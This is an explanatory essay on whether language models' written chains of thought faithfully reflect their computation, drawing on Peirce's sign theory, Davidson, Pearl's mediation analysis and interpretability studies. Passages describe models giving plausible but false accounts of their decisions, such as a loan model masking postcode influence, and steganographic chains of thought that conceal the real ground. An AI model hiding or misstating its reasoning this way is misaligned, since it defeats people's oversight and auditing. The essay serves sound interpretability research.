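# Causally Grounded Explanations and Explanations That Only Resemble Reasoning in Language Models

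## What are indexical and iconic signs, and how do they apply to a model's written reasoning?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece. Its developers train it on a very large body of writing, most of it by people. Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer a question. Researchers call this text a chain of thought, and it becomes part of the model's input for the final answer. Suppose a user asks whether a train that leaves at 9:40 and takes 85 minutes will arrive before eleven. The model might write that 85 minutes is an hour and 25 minutes, that an hour after 9:40 is 10:40, and that another 25 minutes makes it 11:05, and then answer no.

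The passage reads like a record of how the model reached its answer, and it may be one. But a model trained on many worked answers could write the same passage, word for word, even if it reached its answer in a quite different way. Anyone who reads a chain of thought to check a model, for example to find out why it ranked one job applicant above another, needs to know which of these happened.

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce (1839–1914) developed terms that fit this difference. He classified signs by what connects them to the things they stand for, and he distinguished signs that are actually affected by those things from signs that merely resemble them. Researchers who study chains of thought mostly speak of "faithful" and "plausible" explanations instead. Peirce's terms come from outside their field, but they are useful because they lead readers to ask how a sign came about.

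### Icon, index and symbol

Peirce defines a sign as something that stands for something else, its object, to somebody. In the *Collected Papers of Charles Sanders Peirce* (1994), he distinguishes three ways a sign can stand for its object. An icon stands for its object by being like it, as a portrait is like the sitter. An index stands for its object because the object affects it, as the wind turns a weathervane, which then shows the wind's direction. A symbol stands for its object by habit or convention. The word "bird" does not look or sound like a bird, but it means one because English speakers understand it that way. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce's Theory of Signs*, the portrait and weathervane examples go back to his first account of signs, in the 1860s.

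Peirce also defines each kind of sign by whether it depends on its object or on an interpreter. An index would lose the character that makes it a sign if its object were removed. His example is a piece of mould with a bullet hole in it, which is a sign of a shot because "without the shot there would have been no hole". The hole is there whether or not anybody connects it with a shot. An icon would keep the character that makes it a sign even if its object had never existed, as a pencil streak can represent a geometrical line. A symbol would lose that character if nobody interpreted it.

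These definitions are counterfactual, meaning that they concern what would have been the case in other circumstances, so one cannot tell from the sign alone whether it is an index. A drilled hole may look exactly like a bullet hole. Peirce makes a similar point with yardsticks. If a yardstick merely showed a yard as nearly as the eye can judge, it would be an icon. Its value comes from an accurate mechanical comparison with the standard bar in London, which makes it an index. Two sticks of the same length could therefore be different kinds of sign.

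Peirce's 1873 manuscript *On the Nature of Signs* sets a slightly stricter condition than the bullet hole meets. A sign must have a real connection with its object, so that it signifies the object as being a certain way when the object is that way, "and otherwise not". The sign therefore has to vary with the object. A weathervane that has rusted in place and always shows a west wind fails this condition. It is right on some days, but it would have shown a west wind on those days whatever the weather, so nobody can learn the wind's direction from it.

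### Likenesses that are also traces

The three kinds of sign overlap. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, by 1903 Peirce thought pure icons and pure indices were hard, if not impossible, to find, and he knew that a single sign can be iconic, indexical and symbolic at once. "Icon" and "index" are therefore best understood as names for two ways of signifying, and one thing can signify in both ways.

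A photograph both resembles its object and is produced by it. In *What Is a Sign?* (1894), Peirce writes that photographs are in certain respects exactly like their objects, but only because the circumstances of their production "physically forced" them to correspond to nature point by point. He contrasts this with someone who guesses that zebras are obstinate because they look like donkeys, and donkeys are obstinate. The guesser has only the likeness to go on, with no independent knowledge of how the two animals came to be alike.

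Someone who trusts a chain of thought because it looks sensible is treating it as an iconic sign, relying on its resemblance to sound reasoning. To treat it as an indexical sign, like a photograph, the reader would have to know something about how the model produced it, and the text alone does not provide that information.

One of Peirce's examples suggests that a likeness could be detailed enough to be evidence of its own origin. A map without lettering or meridians could still show where a new Arctic island lies, because the outlines of Iceland and Greenland are familiar and nobody is likely to map a second place with the same outlines. This knowledge makes the map an index as well as an icon, because it rules out other sources for the outlines. A parallel argument for a detailed chain of thought would have to rule out other sources for text of that form, and the human reasoning in a language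 model's training data is an obvious one.

A chain of thought can resemble a model's computation in structure, though not in appearance. Peirce calls an icon a diagram when it represents the relations among the parts of a thing by analogous relations among its own parts, and he counts algebraic equations as icons for this reason. Suppose a model multiplies 27 by 14 and writes that 27 times 10 is 270, that 27 times 4 is 108, and that the sum is 378. If its internal computation also forms two partial products and adds them, the written lines are a diagram of that computation. But the model may instead have estimated the rough size of the answer along one path, found the last digit along another, and then combined the two. The same lines would then be a diagram of the schoolbook method rather than of the model's computation.

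Peirce valued icons because observing one can reveal truths about its object beyond those used to make it. A person who debugs a model by reading its reasoning hopes to use the text this way, for example by looking at the third step and finding where the computation went wrong. If the text depicts some other computation, the reader will find only the errors in that one.

### How a model writes a chain of thought

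A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. It turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a mechanism called attention lets the vector at one position take in information from earlier positions, so "bank" has a different vector in a passage about rivers than in a passage about loans. The vectors the model computes at each layer and position are called its activations. The model uses the final layer's activation at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The program running the model then picks a token, adds it to the text, and runs the model again on the longer text.

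This loop produces a chain of thought in the same way as it produces a recipe or a poem. The standard design has no separate component that inspects the activations and reports on them, although training might lead a model to do something similar. The written steps may still help the model reach an answer, because once it has written "10:40", it can read that time and add 25 minutes to it. Chain-of-thought prompting has considerably improved the performance of language models, as *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) recounts, and the "thinking" models behind many recent advances write a long chain before they respond to the user.

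In one sense, everything a model writes is an index, because activations cause every token, including the tokens of a false explanation, much as a painter's hand causes every stroke in a picture of an imaginary battle. Calling a chain of thought an index therefore tells us little unless we specify what it is an index *of*, and the object that matters is the process the text describes. Peirce says that every proposition "professes to be really affected" by the fact to which it refers. The sentence "I added the 25 minutes last" implies that it came from an addition the model made last. Whether it did is a further fact that has to be checked by investigating the model.

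The way developers train these models gives a reason for doubt. In the first and largest stage, they adjust the model to better predict the next token of existing text, which includes proofs, worked exercises, diagnoses with reasons, and people's accounts of how they reached decisions. This training directly yields text with the form of reasoning, but nothing in it compares that text with the model's own activations. In later stages, developers often reward correct final answers, which can favor chains of thought that help the model reach them, but this involves no such comparison either. A model can therefore learn to write text that resembles reasoning without acquiring a process that matches it.

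The likeness is weak evidence of a matching process, but it may still reflect one, since one good way to predict the next line of a worked sum is to do the sum. Wu and Xiao (2026) raise a related worry about self-reference in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI*. They exclude language models from their experiments because such a model may have picked up the word "I" as a statistical regularity of human text. Instead, they train small agents that start with no language.

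### Connection with the world and connection with the computation

Philosophers have applied Peirce's signs to language models, but mostly to ask a different question. In *Peirce and Generative AI*, Legg asks whether a model's words connect with objects in the world. She argues that language models have a form of symbol, because they capture in very fine detail how terms associate with one another. But she thinks they lack indices, which would tie their words to particular things, and she sees their confident falsehoods as evidence of this. She also thinks they have too little iconic structure, by which she mainly means the constraint of logical consistency. Her evidence for this comes from early versions of ChatGPT and from GPT-4, and later models are far better at logic.

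Whether a model's explanation connects with its own computation is a separate question from whether its words connect with the world. A model that had only ever sorted meaningless strings could correctly explain how it sorted them, even though its words connected to nothing outside the machine. A robot whose camera ties the word "cup" to the cup on the table could still give a false account of why it picked the cup up. So even if Legg is right about how words relate to things, chains of thought might be good guides to the computations behind them. The evidence on chains of thought bears on the link between explanation and computation.

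Other recent authors use "index" in further senses. Levin (2026), in *Navigational Thinking as an Emerging Paradigm of Computer Science*, holds that the vector for a word such as "king" is an index because training on real language fixed its position through a causal, though statistical, process. That may well be true, but the process connects the vector to the training text, and it also fixed the vectors behind false explanations. *Understanding the Nature of Generative AI as Threshold Logic in High-Dimensional Space* (2026) applies the terms to the perceptron, a simple unit that divides its inputs into two classes, and treats it as a symbol when it has few inputs and as an index when it has very many. *The meaning of prompts and the prompts of meaning* (2025) applies them to the user's prompt, where a worked example is an icon of the output the user wants and expressions that point to something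 in the context are indices.

Wu and Xiao's experiments come closest to this problem because they study a machine's messages about its own state. Two agents each have a private state with three possible values, and they coordinate by sending each other one of seven tokens. Wu and Xiao count a token as indexical if it carries information mainly about the sender's state, if the rule for encoding that state stays the same across contexts, and if performance drops when the channel is removed. These criteria can be measured, unlike Peirce's as they stand. But the agents' tokens do not look like reasoning, so the experiments do not address the problem of messages that are easy to produce and only resemble reasoning.

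### Faithful and plausible

Most research on chains of thought uses two other terms, "faithful" and "plausible". An explanation is faithful if it accurately represents the process that produced the answer, and plausible if a reader finds it convincing, regardless of what produced the answer. Alon Jacovi and Yoav Goldberg argued in 2020 for keeping the two separate. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* cites them when it defines faithfulness as the extent to which the steps in the chain correspond to the reasoning mechanisms the model actually uses.

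Either property can occur without the other. The train calculation is plausible even if the model guessed. If a model chose a multiple-choice answer because it was the longest and said so, its explanation would be faithful but unpersuasive. Plausibility depends on how a reader perceives the text, so an explanation can be plausible just by resembling good reasoning. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025) warn in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models* that people may mistake "decorative" reasoning for genuine reasoning, so they track the model's activations as it reasons instead of relying on what it writes.

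Faithfulness is closer to what Peirce meant by an index, but it is defined by accuracy rather than dependence. A text can be accurate by luck, like a weathervane rusted in place pointing west on a day of west wind. A text can also depend on the process it describes and still be inaccurate, like a weathervane whose arrow is bolted on at a right angle, which turns with the wind but always points the wrong way. An explanation is causally grounded, in the sense that matters for checking a model, when its claims both depend on the process they describe and describe it correctly. This dependence is more complicated for a chain of thought than for a weathervane, because the text comes between the computation that produced it and the answer that follows.

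## What must cause what for an explanation to be causally grounded?

Every chain of thought is evidence of whatever caused it, but it can show how the model reached its answer only if it depends on the process it describes. The answer may also depend on the chain of thought, because that text is part of the model's input when it answers. Researchers have used the word "faithful" for both kinds of dependence.

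### Three separate conditions

Suppose a bank uses a language model to screen loan applications. For one applicant, the model writes several lines of reasoning, including the remark that her income is too low for the loan, and then answers "refuse".

The remark may depend on the process it describes (the production link), meaning that the model would not have written it if her income had played no part in the refusal. The answer may also depend on the remark (the use link), meaning that the model would have answered differently if it had read a different remark at that point. Finally, the remark may be accurate, meaning that her low income did lead to the refusal.

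Both links concern what would have happened in other circumstances, so researchers test them by intervention. They set one part of a system to a chosen value and observe what changes downstream. The use link is fairly easy to test because anyone can edit a text and let the model continue from it. To test the production link, a researcher has to change the internal computation, either directly or through the input, and check whether the text changes to match.

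None of the three conditions guarantees another. A model might write "income too low" about every applicant it refuses. The remark is accurate for applicants who were refused because of their income, but the model would have written it anyway, so it doesn't depend on how the model reached its decision. Another model might write that an applicant's employment history is thin whenever her postcode has counted against her, and never otherwise. This remark is false, but it depends closely on how the model reached its decision, so an auditor who noticed the pattern could use it to detect the influence of postcodes.

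An accurate report can lack the use link. When a user asks for the capital of France, a model may retrieve "Paris", write that it recalls Paris as the capital, and answer "Paris". The sentence came from the retrieval and describes it correctly, but the model would give the same answer if somebody deleted the sentence. A false report can also influence the answer. For example, a researcher might insert into the loan reasoning a sentence stating that the model has compared this applicant with a thousand earlier borrowers. The model never made that comparison, but it might refuse the loan because of the sentence.

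Causal grounding requires the production link and accuracy. It does not always require the use link, as the Paris example shows. But chains of thought are full of words like "so" and "therefore", which imply that one step led to the next and the last step led to the answer. When the text implies that the answer came from the written steps, it is accurate only if the use link holds.

Recent definitions of faithfulness differ in which of these conditions they require. In *Breaking the Chain*, Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2026) require the use link: they call a model faithful if its final decision causally depends on the intermediate text. They add that agreement between the text and the answer does not establish this dependence, since the model could have reached the same answer by a shortcut from the input. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (2026)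 treats faithfulness as a relation between how information flows through the model's internal states and how the text gradually expresses it, which is closer to the production link.

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) sets a stricter standard, under which the text must describe a correct causal abstraction of the computation behind the answer, meaning a simplified causal model that is true of that computation. The paper lists causal relevance, causal dependence, completeness and soundness as requirements, so it combines conditions on causes with conditions on content. The text need not report every internal computation, which seems right, because even the best explanation of a loan decision would leave out nearly all of the network's arithmetic. Because these definitions differ so much, two studies could agree on all the facts about a chain of thought and still disagree about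 whether it is causally grounded.

### Having a reason and acting because of it

Low income can be a good reason for refusing a loan even if it had nothing to do with a particular refusal. Philosophers of action found the same gap in people's explanations of their own actions. In his 1963 essay "Actions, Reasons, and Causes", which appears in *Essays on Actions and Events* (2001), Donald Davidson treats a reason as a pair: a favorable attitude toward actions of some kind and a belief that this action is of that kind. A man who exercises may want to lose weight and believe that exercise will help, which makes his exercising look sensible. But if he goes to the gym only for the company, he has that reason to exercise but doesn't exercise because of it. An explanation that only cites his desire and belief leaves out the idea that "the agent performed the action because he had the reason", and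 Davidson argues that this "because" is causal.

Davidson's opponents thought that a reason explains an action by redescribing it and fitting it into a familiar pattern. One of them, Melden, discussed a driver who raises his arm to signal. The driver is approaching a turn and knows that he ought to signal and how to do it. Davidson replies that none of these facts explains why he raised his arm. They could all be true of a driver who raised his arm to wave at a friend.

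According to *Reasons, actions, and the will*, many of Davidson's contemporaries were convinced that reasons could not be causes, and he was mainly responsible for overturning that consensus. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the causal view as dominant, though some philosophers still think we explain an action by showing how the agent's reasons made it intelligible to him.

A chain of thought that gives good grounds for an answer makes the answer look sensible, just as the approaching turn makes the driver's raised arm look sensible. Davidson's point applies to models whether or not they have wants or beliefs. It requires only a difference between considerations that support an output and considerations that helped produce it, and any system that can write an argument can show that difference.

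Davidson also saw that being caused by a suitable reason is not enough to make a movement intentional. Speaks (2004), in *Davidson's "Actions, Reasons, and Causes"*, quotes his later example of a climber who wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that he could do this by loosening his hold. The thought so unnerves him that his hold loosens. His want and belief cause the movement and would have given him a reason for it, but he does not let go intentionally.

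A chain of thought can affect an answer in a similarly wrong way. Suppose the text argues for option B, but the model answers B only because the letter B occurs so often in the text. The use link holds and the argument supports the answer, but the answer does not depend on the argument. A researcher who deleted the whole text would see the answer change and might wrongly conclude that the model had followed the reasoning. To discover the mistake, she would have to reverse the argument while leaving the letters in place.

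### When the text is part of the process

People usually explain an action after performing it, whereas a model writes its chain of thought before it gives its answer. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) reports a proposal by Levy and colleagues to regard the chain as an "externalized computational state" rather than as communication. On this view, the chain resembles the small digits people carry when they add on paper, which they write because they need them for the next column, not to inform a reader.

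The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist emphasizes this role in *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*. A model has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a limited number of computations in sequence before it produces a token. It can go further only by writing down a result and reading it again, as with "10:40" in the train calculation, which makes the written tokens a bottleneck for any longer sequential calculation. A row of dots in place of the text normally gives no benefit. Developers can specially train a model to benefit from dots, but the dots carry no information, so they still do not let it perform more steps in sequence.

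This is a strong argument for the use link on hard problems. If a model solves a problem that needs more consecutive steps than its layers allow, the answer must have depended on the text. But the model may not have used the text in the way a reader would expect. nostalgebraist describes a text that appears to argue for an answer on one ground while its wording secretly encodes another, a practice known as steganography. He expects models to do this only if something in their training pushes them to conceal their reasoning.

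Because of the loop, a line can also describe a step that comes after it. In the train calculation, "an hour after 9:40 is 10:40" may report an addition that the model has just carried out, so it needs the production link. "I will try the larger factor first" instead announces a later step. It becomes accurate if the model reads it and, as a result, tries the larger factor first, so it needs the use link.

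### Three causal diagrams

*How Likely Do LLMs with CoT Mimic Human Reasoning?* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses diagrams to show how the instruction a model receives, its chain of thought and its answer could be causally related. An arrow from one to another means that changing the first can change the second. In a causal chain, the instruction affects the answer only through the chain of thought. In a common-cause structure, the instruction affects the chain of thought and the answer separately, and the chain of thought does not affect the answer. In a mixture of the two, the instruction affects the answer both directly and through the chain of thought.

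| Structure | Arrows | If someone changes only the text | If someone changes only the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal chain | prompt → text → answer | The answer can change | The answer stays the same |
| Common cause | text ← prompt → answer | The answer stays the same | The answer can change |
| Mixture | prompt → text → answer, and prompt → answer | The answer can change | The answer can change |

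The last two columns describe interventions, so an experimenter can tell the structures apart. Bao and colleagues corrupted the reasoning steps while keeping the instruction constant, then altered the instruction while keeping the steps constant. They tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, a 2023 model, so the results are now useful mainly as an illustration of the method. On school math word problems, random numbers in the steps cut accuracy from 74.2 to 1.8 percent, while a sentence in the instruction suggesting a wrong answer made no significant difference, which is the pattern of a causal chain. On the addition of large numbers, corrupted steps made no significant difference, but the misleading sentence cut accuracy from 78.2 to 22.8 percent, which is the pattern of a common cause. They also described a fourth structure, isolation, in which neither the instruction nor the steps affect the answer, but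 they set it aside.

A model can follow any of these structures because the standard design permits all three arrows. When the model writes the answer, its attention mechanism can draw on both the prompt and the chain of thought. Whether the model uses both for a given task depends on what it learned in training, and the same model can behave differently across tasks, as GPT-3.5 Turbo did.

Bao and colleagues interpret the causal chain as real reasoning and the common cause as only explaining, where the model already has a latent belief about the answer and produces text to match it. *Correlation or Causation* (2025) applies the same interpretation to newer models that have a separate thinking stage before the chain of thought. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) likewise treats a direct path from prompt to answer as a shortcut around the text, and concludes that when the model takes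 this shortcut, the text no longer represents the computation behind the answer.

That conclusion is too strong. Low air pressure causes both a falling barometer reading and the storm that follows. Resetting the needle would not prevent the storm, but the barometer still indicates the pressure accurately. nostalgebraist draws a similar diagram for a language model, with arrows from the model's "actual reasoning" to both the text and the answer, and expects it to apply when a question is easy. The text may then accurately report reasoning that also produced the answer directly. He therefore argues that an explanation can be faithful even if the answer does not depend on the text alone. Such dependence also does not guarantee faithfulness, because the text could contain hidden messages.

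The two common-cause diagrams have the same shape but different common causes. In the diagram of Bao and colleagues, the common cause is the instruction, and nothing represents the internal process. The instruction might set off one process that produces both the answer and the text, as low pressure produces both the storm and the barometer reading. It might instead set off two processes, one that produces the answer and another that writes sensible-looking steps for that kind of question. The text is an index of the process behind the answer only in the first case. Editing the prompt and the text cannot distinguish the two cases, because in both the answer should change with the prompt but not with the text. Testing the production link therefore requires evidence from inside the model. *From Concept Alignment to Causal Grounding* (2026), for example, investigates whether the chain of thought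 engages the same internal concepts that support the model's direct answer.

### How much of an effect passes through the text

In many real cases, the prompt probably influences the answer both directly and through the text the model writes. The question is then how much of the influence passes through the text. Statisticians call influence through an intermediate mediation. For example, the prompt may contain a hint, a sentence that suggests an answer, such as "I think it is B". The hint may change what the model writes, and the new text may change the answer. The hint may also affect the answer directly, when the model attends to the prompt while producing the answer.

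*Direct and Indirect Effects* (Pearl, 2013; first published in 2001) gives general definitions of these quantities. These definitions require two combinations that do not normally occur: a prompt with the hint followed by the text the model writes without it, and a prompt without the hint followed by the text the model writes with it. The numbers below are invented for illustration, and each is the probability that the model gives the hinted answer.

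| | Text the model writes without the hint | Text the model writes with the hint |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt without the hint | 0.10 | 0.40 |
| Prompt with the hint | 0.50 | 0.70 |

We write P(h, t) for these numbers, where h is 1 if the prompt contains the hint and t is 1 if the text is one the model writes when given the hint.

The total effect compares the two situations that occur naturally, with the hint and without it. It is P(1, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.70 − 0.10 = 0.60.

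The natural direct effect is the change in P when the hint is added to the prompt but the text stays as it would have been without the hint. It is P(1, 0) − P(0, 0) = 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40.

The natural indirect effect is the change in P when the hint is left out of the prompt but the text is changed to what it would have been with the hint. It is P(0, 1) − P(0, 0) = 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

An indirect effect of 0.30 means that the hint changed the text and that the changed text affected the answer. The text can transmit this influence without mentioning the hint, by arguing for B on other grounds. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) applies mediation analysis to real models in cases where the text doesn't mention the hint.

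A natural direct effect differs from a controlled direct effect, for which the experimenter fixes the intermediate at a chosen value in every case. In Pearl's example, a patient takes aspirin only when he receives a certain drug, and the drug works for him only in combination with aspirin. The drug has no natural direct effect, because it does nothing if his aspirin intake stays at its untreated level of zero. But if the experimenter gives him aspirin whether or not he receives the drug, the drug works, so its controlled direct effect is not zero. Similarly, a hint might have no effect when it precedes text the model wrote without the hint, and a large effect when it precedes text a researcher wrote.

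Natural effects are hard to measure in human subjects. As Pearl explains, the only way to find out how much aspirin an untreated patient would take under treatment is to treat him, and then he is no longer untreated. Language models avoid this problem because researchers can run the same model on the same question with and without the hint, save both texts, and place either one after either prompt. A standard model computes its answer from the words in its context, so a pasted text has the same effect as an identical one it has just written. However, some of these combinations would rarely occur otherwise, such as a text containing "as the user suggests" after a prompt with no suggestion in it.

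### Why the parts do not add up

In the example, the direct and indirect effects sum to 0.70, but the total effect is 0.60. The two figures differ because the hint and the text interact, meaning that the effect of each depends on the other. Changing the text raises the probability by 0.30 when the hint is absent from the prompt, but by only 0.20, from 0.50 to 0.70, when the hint is present.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions, and its response to each is fixed for every combination of prompt and text. It gives the hinted answer to 10 of them in every combination. Adding the hint to the prompt without changing the text makes it give the hinted answer to 40 more. Changing only the text does so for 30 more, and making both changes does so for 60 more. In the simplest case, where no question requires both changes, either change alone would be enough for 10 of these 60. The direct and indirect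 effects both include those 10 questions, so their sum counts them twice.

Pearl proves that the total effect always equals the direct effect minus the indirect effect of the reverse change. Here the reverse change starts with the hint in the prompt and the text that was written with the hint present, then replaces that text with the text from the run without the hint. This moves the probability from 0.70 to 0.50, an effect of −0.20, so the total effect is 0.40 − (−0.20) = 0.60. In a linear system, where each variable's effect doesn't depend on the level of the other, reversing a change reverses the sign of its effect, so the direct and indirect effects sum to the total effect.

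Interaction can also make the direct and indirect effects add up to less than the total effect. Pearl (2014), in *Interpretation and Identification of Causal Mediation*, works through invented figures for a training program that raises students' exam success partly by getting them to do more homework. The total effect is 0.46, the direct effect 0.32 and the indirect effect only 0.035, because homework helps much more with the program than without it. Pearl distinguishes the share of the effect owed to mediation, about 30 percent, which would disappear if homework could not respond to the program, from the share mediation explains by itself, about 7 percent. In the hint example, the share owed to the text is 0.20 out of 0.60, or a third, and the share the text explains by itself is 0.30 out of 0.60, or a half. Neither share is the single correct measure of how much of the hint's influence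 went through the chain of thought.

Some authors define the direct and indirect effects so that they add up to the total effect. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (2015) recounts that Robins and Greenland had already defined the direct effect in 1992 as the "pure direct effect". They paired it with a "total indirect effect", which measures the effect of changing the text while the hint stays in the prompt. In the example this is 0.70 − 0.50 = 0.20, and 0.40 + 0.20 = 0.60. One can also measure the direct effect with the hinted text in place, which gives 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30, and add the indirect effect of 0.30 to get the same total. Pearl objects to calculating the indirect effect by subtracting the direct effect from the total, because the result does not describe the same direction of change as those two effects.

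Terminology varies between papers. *Sensitivity analysis for unobserved confounding of direct and indirect effects* (2017) uses "natural indirect effect" for what Robins and Greenland called the total indirect effect. Two studies could therefore report natural indirect effects of 0.30 and 0.20 for the same hint, even if all four probabilities were the same in both.

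## Can a reader tell from the text which steps mattered?

Most people who check a chain of thought just read it, which tests only whether it resembles good reasoning. Still, people can often pick out the decisive line of a proof, so perhaps they can also pick out the steps that mattered in a chain of thought. Researchers have tested this by asking people and AI models to guess those steps, then comparing their guesses with the results of experiments on the model that wrote the text.

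### Guessing which sentence influenced another

In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) gave 80 university graduates 50 multiple-choice questions about chains of thought that two open models had written for grade-school math problems. Each question asked which of four earlier sentences would change the meaning of a marked target sentence if it were deleted. The researchers had found the answer by deleting each of the four in turn and having the model write the target again; only one deletion changed the target's meaning. Participants were also shown how the changed sentence began. They were right 29 percent of the time, against 25 percent for guessing, and nobody scored above 48 percent. On the 25 questions where at least half of them chose the same option, that option was right 40 percent of the time.

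One question suggests why the task is so hard. In it, a man runs three 60-meter sprints three times a week, and the target sentence states that each sprint is 60 meters. The candidate that influenced the target was a filler sentence in which the model proposes to go step by step, not the earlier sentence giving the 60-meter figure. Deleting that earlier sentence made no difference, presumably because the prompt also contains the figure. Without the filler, the model started a different sentence, but it may well have stated the length of a sprint soon afterwards. The experiment measures influence on the next sentence, and some of that influence affects only the order in which the model says things. So someone could do badly on this test and still know which steps mattered for the answer.

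### Resampling from a prefix

*Legibility is Not Interpretability*, by Kevin Du and colleagues, measures how much a step matters for the answer. The researchers stop a chain of thought after some step, let the model finish it many times from there, and count how often it reaches the same answer as in the original run. The model picks its tokens partly at random, so the continuations differ. The researchers then repeat the procedure one step later. The change in the rate is the step's advantage, a term they take from reinforcement learning, the training of models by reward. If V(s) is the share of continuations from the text s that end in the original answer, the advantage of the next step a is

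A(s, a) = V(s followed by a) − V(s).

The researchers used three small open models from the Qwen3 family, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and 180 mathematics problems, 30 from each of six benchmarks ranging from grade-school exercises to competition problems. Each model wrote 10 responses per problem, and the researchers ran 50 continuations from every step. Even 50 continuations leave so much noise that, in the worst case, comparing two neighboring steps would reliably detect only changes of about 0.28 or more. The researchers therefore pooled the counts over stretches where the rate seemed constant and looked for jumps between them. They called a step consequential if its advantage was very probably larger than 0.1 in either direction, and only about 2 percent of steps qualified. The method works less well when the rate rises gradually, because it may attribute the whole rise to a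 single step.

Two steps in a response to a competition geometry problem look like routine self-checks. In the first, the model writes that it may have made an error in the problem setup and proposes to check again. In the second, it writes that the error may be in the coordinates of point A. The first step had no effect on the probability of reaching the final answer. The second raised it from about 52 to about 94 percent, an advantage of 0.42, because it uncovered a wrong sign. A reader who worked through the geometry could discover that the second check corrected a mistake. But to know how much the check mattered, the reader would also need to know how often the model would have found the mistake in some other way, which the text doesn't show.

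An answer can depend heavily on a step with a low advantage. Suppose a model would write a certain subtotal 95 percent of the time. It reaches its original answer in 90 percent of continuations after writing that subtotal, and in 10 percent after writing anything else. Before this step the rate is 0.95 × 0.90 + 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.86, so the subtotal's advantage is only 0.90 − 0.86 = 0.04. Du and colleagues prove that the advantage is (1 − p) × D, where p is the probability that the model writes the step and D is the difference between the rates after this step and after any other. Steps the model was almost certain to write therefore score close to zero. A researcher has to edit the text to find out whether the answer depends on such a step.

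### How well AI judges find the consequential steps

Du and colleagues then asked four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, to estimate each step's advantage from the text. These judges received the question, the correct answer and the complete response, which is more than many human readers have. The researchers also trained versions of the same four models, called critics, on resampling data to predict the rate after each step.

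Each score below is the proportion of flagged steps that were consequential, averaged over stricter and looser cutoffs for flagging. A random ranking scores about 0.02 because so few steps are consequential. Even a perfect reader would score below 1, because the labels come from noisy estimates. The researchers estimated this limit, the noise ceiling, by using half of the continuations to predict the labels computed from the other half.

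| Reader | Responses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | All | about 0.02 |
| Best judge without special training | All | 0.065–0.080 |
| Trained critics | Those with a wrong final answer | 0.18–0.32 |
| Trained critics | Those with a correct final answer | 0.065–0.10 |
| Noise ceiling | All | about 0.6 |

The critics may have succeeded on wrong answers partly by picking the step that states the final answer. That step is easy to recognize, and in wrong responses it is often the consequential one, apparently because the model makes up an answer at the end instead of working toward it. In correct responses, the consequential steps include those where the model arrives at a way to solve the problem. The critics mostly missed these steps, which are probably the ones a reader would most like to find.

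The judges improved with size, so the much stronger models now available might do better. But the largest critics did hardly better than the smallest, which suggests that the text contains little information about which steps matter beyond what the critics already used. Unlike ordinary readers, the critics had learned in training which kinds of sentence tend to accompany a change in the rate. Any success they had therefore depended on known connections between the text and the model's behavior, and not just on how sensible the text looked.

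Text that suits human readers may also be less useful for training a model. *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) compared several kinds of reasoning text as training material. Text from DeepSeek-R1 improved other models the most, but people rated it the hardest to follow and the least faithful.

### Answers that are likely from the first step

Qwen3 models have an optional thinking mode, in which they write a much longer chain of thought. Du and colleagues studied it only in the smallest model and on three of the benchmarks. They counted the responses in which the model was clearly more likely than not to reach the correct answer from the first step to the last. Thinking mode raised the share of such responses from 24 to 61 percent. Almost all of this increase was matched by a drop in responses in which success never became likely. Responses that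 began badly and recovered showed no comparable increase.

Their result implies that in most of these responses no later step turned a probable failure into a probable success, so a reader who looks for the decisive step will probably pick one that only looks decisive. They also conclude that the model has effectively solved these problems before its response begins. That goes too far, because every continuation they counted included all the reasoning the model still had to write. A competent student who starts a long division is very likely to get it right, but she does not have the answer yet.

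Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, provide better evidence that some later steps don't affect the answer. They estimated how probable each answer would be if the model had to answer immediately after a given step. Models often moved from changing guesses to a stable, confident answer in a single step, well before they stopped reasoning, and later steps didn't change that answer's probability. Stopping the models at this point shortened their reasoning by up to 55 percent, with hardly any loss of performance.

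A model can also keep weighing considerations in its chain of thought when little is left to decide. In another experiment, Du and colleagues gave the smallest model, in thinking mode, 100 forum posts in which people ask whether they behaved badly. When the prompt contained no suggestion, 58 percent of responses had at least one consequential step. When the prompt mentioned that an expert thought the poster was not in the wrong, only 15 percent did, and the model agreed with the expert 95 percent of the time. But the responses were almost as long, averaging about 16 steps instead of 19.

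### What displayed reasoning does to its readers

People read a model's reasoning mainly to decide whether to accept its answer. In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a preregistered study of 559 people to test whether seeing the reasoning helps them decide. Participants solved ten logic problems modeled on the American law school admission test, with help from an AI model. One group saw only the model's answers, another also saw a summary of its reasoning, and a third saw its full reasoning before they could reveal the answer.

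| | Answer only | Summary and answer | Full reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved, out of 10 | 6.18 | 6.11 | 5.46 |
| Participants' own estimate | 7.92 | 8.07 | 7.91 |
| Trust in the AI, from 1 to 5 | 3.61 | 3.83 | 3.80 |

The first two groups are easier to compare because both used GPT-5. The summaries increased trust without improving performance. The poor result for full reasoning is harder to interpret because that group used a different model, gpt-oss-20b, and had to press a button to see the answer. The model was different because GPT-5's full reasoning is hidden. The researchers chose problems on which both models score 5 out of 10, so a difference in the models' accuracy can't explain the result, but the other differences still could.

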